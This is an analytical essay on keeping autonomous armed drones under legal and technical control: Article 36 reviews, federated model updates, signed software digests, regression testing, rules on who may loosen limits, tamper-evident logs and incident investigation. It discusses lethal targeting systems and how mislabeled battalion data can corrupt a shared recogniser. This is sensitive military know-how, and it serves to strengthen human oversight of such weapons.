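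In one version of the scenario, a delay would make the attack infeasible unless Alpha used autonomous weapons. A commander might therefore want the drones, but that wouldn't make them lawful. The commander would still have to rule out alternatives such as a piloted drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The compendium also raises the possibility of attacking the road instead. Small drones probably couldn't close it, and closing it might cut off the villages.

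On these assumptions, a reviewer could reasonably approve the drones for short flights in clear weather, against truck types they have been tested on, with no homes inside the blast distance. The commander would still have to judge each attack, because an Article 36 review approves a weapon for a kind of use, not a particular strike. AIR-353, a similar scenario involving an armed group, is easier to decide because the ammunition travels in three ordinary commercial trucks, and a drone that selects targets by vehicle type could not tell them from anyone else's.

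### Changes that make old evidence unreliable

Retraining the recogniser for trucks meant that most of the evidence about armoured vehicles no longer applied. Armies may soon make such changes often. Scaleout describes packaging updated models and sending them to individual drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention". It reasons, sensibly, that camouflage, snow and new types of vehicle make an old model less accurate.

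Scaleout's system also learns from several units. Each ground station trains the model on data its own battalion has gathered, and the stations share the resulting changes to the model but not the data. The system combines these changes into a common model and returns it to every station. This is federated learning, and the usual way to combine the models is a weighted average:

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,w_k$$

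Here *w_k* stands for the parameters that station *k* produced, *n_k* is the number of training examples at that station and *N* is the total across all stations. A battalion that meets a new kind of camouflage can thereby improve the recogniser for all the other battalions.

If a battalion labels a destroyed farm lorry as a military truck and trains on the picture, the error enters the common model, and a reviewer can't find the picture because it never left the battalion. Wrong labels are especially likely in combat data because nobody may have inspected the target afterwards. Each station should therefore keep its training pictures and labels for inspectors to examine on site, and people should not treat the drone's own output as the correct label.

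Scaleout's chief executive has said that people retrain and approve models on the ground, so "without manual intervention" may refer only to delivering them. A buyer should have the approval step written into the contract. Sending an update to every drone at once also spreads any new fault to all of them. It is safer to run the new model on unarmed drones first and record what it would have attacked, while the armed drones keep the approved model.

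Adding a target class can affect whether the software applies the area limit correctly. Scaleout's drone estimates the distance to a vehicle from its apparent size and the known dimensions of its type. If the software assumes a truck is 3 metres wide and the real one is 2.4 metres, it overestimates the distance by 25 per cent. It would place a truck 200 metres away at 250 metres, and could therefore misjudge whether the truck is inside the permitted area.

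A new processor can change the errors the compressed network makes and how fast it runs. If each picture takes 90 milliseconds to process instead of 30, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 1.8 metres between pictures instead of 0.6. Scaleout's software ranks targets with a weighted formula, and the weights are part of the mission data, so changing one weight can send the drone to a different vehicle with no change to the program or the model.

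### Signatures, version records and regression tests

An army needs to know that each drone carries the software its reviewers approved. To check this, engineers run the approved files through a hash function, which produces a short string called a digest. Changing even one of the neural network's millions of parameters gives a different digest. The approving officer signs the digest with a secret key. Each time the drone starts, it computes the digest of its installed files and uses the matching public key to check that digest against the signature. If the check fails, the drone should not arm.

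A signature shows who approved the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they work correctly. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so each approval also needs an expiry date, which a drone can enforce without a communications link. Before launch, the crew should confirm that every drone has the approved combination of versions, because nobody may have tested a swarm in which only some drones have been updated.

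The version record should cover everything that can affect an attack: the model, its confidence thresholds and compression settings, the flight software, the monitor, the processor, the map and the target rankings, each linked to its test results. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal architecture for AI agents, including autonomous weapons, that ties version digests to approvals by a named officer. It argues that controls written by the organisation using an agent can restrict what the agent reaches without settling whose authority it acts under. There is no record yet of how this proposal would work in a war.

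Regression tests repeat every test the previous version passed, to check whether the updated version still passes them. The average error rate can fall even when an update introduces new errors. Suppose the old model wrongly flagged 100 of 10,000 civilian vehicles and the new one wrongly flags 80. Of those 80, 50 may be vehicles the old model correctly left alone, and all 50 may be milk tankers. The update would then make the drones safer on average but much more dangerous to milk tanker drivers.

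The test set also has to change, because engineers who tune each new model on the same pictures will eventually fit the model to the test. An independent team should keep part of the set. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires regression testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and further testing of any new operating state.

Flight trials are harder to repeat. It takes about 3,000 flights without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000. If each flight lasts 20 minutes, that is 1,000 flight hours. An army that wanted to test a new model this way every week would need six drones in the air day and night. It can reuse evidence about parts that the update can't affect, such as an isolated timer, but it will have to update the recogniser less often or accept weaker evidence about it.

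### When a fresh review is due

The GGE's December draft called for a review of any change with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked delegates to delete the word "significant". The request was reasonable, because the engineer who made a change will often be the one who decides whether its impact is significant. The chair removed the recommendation on 3 September.

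Removing the word would create another problem, because lawyers who had to review every correction to a battery display would have less time for the changes that matter. Directive 3000.09 is more specific. It requires a new senior review of a previously approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. "Substantially" is still open to argument, so an army should write rules defining which changes qualify before the first update arrives.

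| Change | Tests to repeat | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Area, time or number of attacks, within the approved bounds | Automatic check of the mission file | No, but the commander must approve the mission |
| Any limit beyond the approved bounds | All tests that depend on that limit | Yes |
| New map or list of protected sites | Date, accuracy and a comparison with the old version | Only if the source or method has changed |
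| Retrained model, same target classes | All recogniser tests, on the drone's own processor | Yes, with a shorter review if no error rate has risen |
| New target class or target ranking | All recogniser tests, distance estimates and full attack trials | Yes |
| New processor | Timing, error rates and the monitor's ability to override | Yes, if timing or errors have changed |
| Repair to software that cannot affect flight or attacks | Regression tests and proof that it is isolated | No |

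Engineers should compare each software version with the last one that lawyers reviewed. Suppose ten updates each raise the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks significant, but together they double the rate from 1 to 2 per cent.

Blycha and colleagues take the stricter view that any model update or retraining after a review should trigger a new review. This is a good default for the part of a weapon that selects targets, because nobody can tell from a retrained network's parameters what it will do differently, but it would be excessive for the rest of the drone.

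### Who may loosen a limit

The legal review sets the widest limits, the commander chooses narrower ones for the mission, and the crew enters them. Reviewers, commander and crew should each be able to tighten a limit, but not loosen one that someone else has set. The software can enforce this by always using the strictest value. For example, if the review allows 20 minutes, the commander allows 15 and the crew enters 30, the limit is 15 minutes.

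"Stricter" needs a definition for each setting. Raising the confidence threshold for trucks prevents attacks, but raising it for people allows more of them. A crew member who raised every threshold to be careful would weaken the protection for bystanders.

Loosening a limit should require approval from the commander and a second person who doesn't report to the crew, with a recorded reason and new surveillance. Neither may approve anything beyond what the legal review allows. The second person is most useful when someone needs an exception in a hurry, which will occasionally happen. After launch, only an authenticated order from the commander should extend a permission, and a drone that can't receive such an order should keep its existing limits.

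### Records that outlast the drone

An armed drone usually destroys itself and its memory when it attacks. The army should therefore store as many records as possible on the ground before launch, although they will not show what the drone's sensors detected. These records should include the mission file, the software digests, the surveillance the commander relied on and the names of everyone who approved the flight.

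In Scaleout's system, each detection record contains the recogniser's output and the time. The drone stores these records until it has a link, then shares them with the ground and other drones. This works well for a reconnaissance drone that returns, but an armed drone that explodes before it regains a link destroys any records it has not yet shared.

Investigators would also need the drone's estimated position and the likely error, the state of the link, every override by the monitor, the use of its permission and the targets it refused. At 30 milliseconds per picture, a 20-minute flight produces 40,000 pictures, and a 200-byte entry for each would total only 8 megabytes. At 100 kilobytes each, the pictures from the last ten seconds alone total about 33 megabytes, which would take more than four minutes to send at one megabit per second.

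Sending one picture would take less than a second, so the drone could try to send its best view of the target and a short summary before the final approach, though jamming may prevent this. An unarmed drone could also follow each armed one, film the attack and return, but this would occupy half of the eight unarmed drones and leave fewer to search. An army that decides it can't spare them accepts that some attacks will be impossible to investigate, and the legal reviewer should know that before approving the drones.

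The records also need protection from later editing. If each entry includes a cryptographic digest of the one before, then after an entry is altered or deleted, the digest in the next entry will no longer match. An independent office should hold a copy of the records.

### Investigating a wrong attack

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS used "must" in requiring states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of IHL. For AIR-353, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what measures ensure that the weapon's target identification is documented so that a state can investigate properly.

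If one of the 12 drones destroys a civilian lorry in the pass, the army should first ground every drone with the same software, because the others may make the same mistake. It should also preserve the files before anyone installs a correction. Investigators then need evidence from outside the drone, such as wreckage, witnesses and satellite images, because a drone that had drifted 100 metres would still have recorded a lawful position.

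If a picture survives, investigators can run it through the same model on the same type of processor. If the recogniser classifies the lorry as a military truck every time, they should test similar lorries to learn how common the error is. They may instead find that it identified the type correctly, but the army had sold the truck to a farmer. Or the recogniser's confidence may have been too low to classify the vehicle until someone lowered the threshold that morning. These checks require the army to keep every version it has flown, which is easy to neglect when a new model arrives each month.

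The cause affects who is responsible for the attack. Responsibility differs among a commander who reasonably relied on honestly reported test results, a commander who ignored a warning about fog, and an engineer who hid a known failure. Technical investigators should be independent of the manufacturer and the unit. They should pass evidence of a possible crime to prosecutors, and the army should send the findings to the legal reviewer, who may need to withdraw the approval.

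### Whether reviewers and testers can keep up

Reviews, tests and investigations need skilled people, and the best time to require all of this is before an army signs a contract. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examine how states are changing their buying procedures to adopt military AI faster. They conclude that procurement can put legal and political commitments into effect, "but only if deliberately structured to do so". They recommend that states adapt their procedures to those commitments, publish clear expectations for suppliers and discuss responsible procurement internationally.

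Speed and care can conflict even within a single policy. SIPRI cites the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI strategy, which called for appropriate care from the start of a project while keeping development at the pace the national defence strategy needs. A buyer under time pressure can still insist on access to test data, old software versions and training records, but it will have much less leverage once it depends on the product.

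In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of major weapons to be cut from 94 people to about 45. His memo cited an internal review that had found redundant work. The armed services run most of the trials themselves, so the cut doesn't mean that American weapons testing has halved. But the office gives Congress and the Pentagon's leaders assessments independent of the people buying the weapons, and it now has fewer staff to make them, while learned software is making weapons harder to assess.

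Frequent updates could overwhelm even a well-staffed review office. If an army has ten types of drone and updates each type's model monthly, it has 120 updates a year to assess. At three weeks' work each, they would occupy eight reviewers full time, leaving no time for other weapons. Automated regression tests would reduce the load, but someone still has to decide whether the tests resemble the conditions the drones will face next. If the army has only four reviewers, it should update half as often and release a new model early only when the old one has become dangerous.
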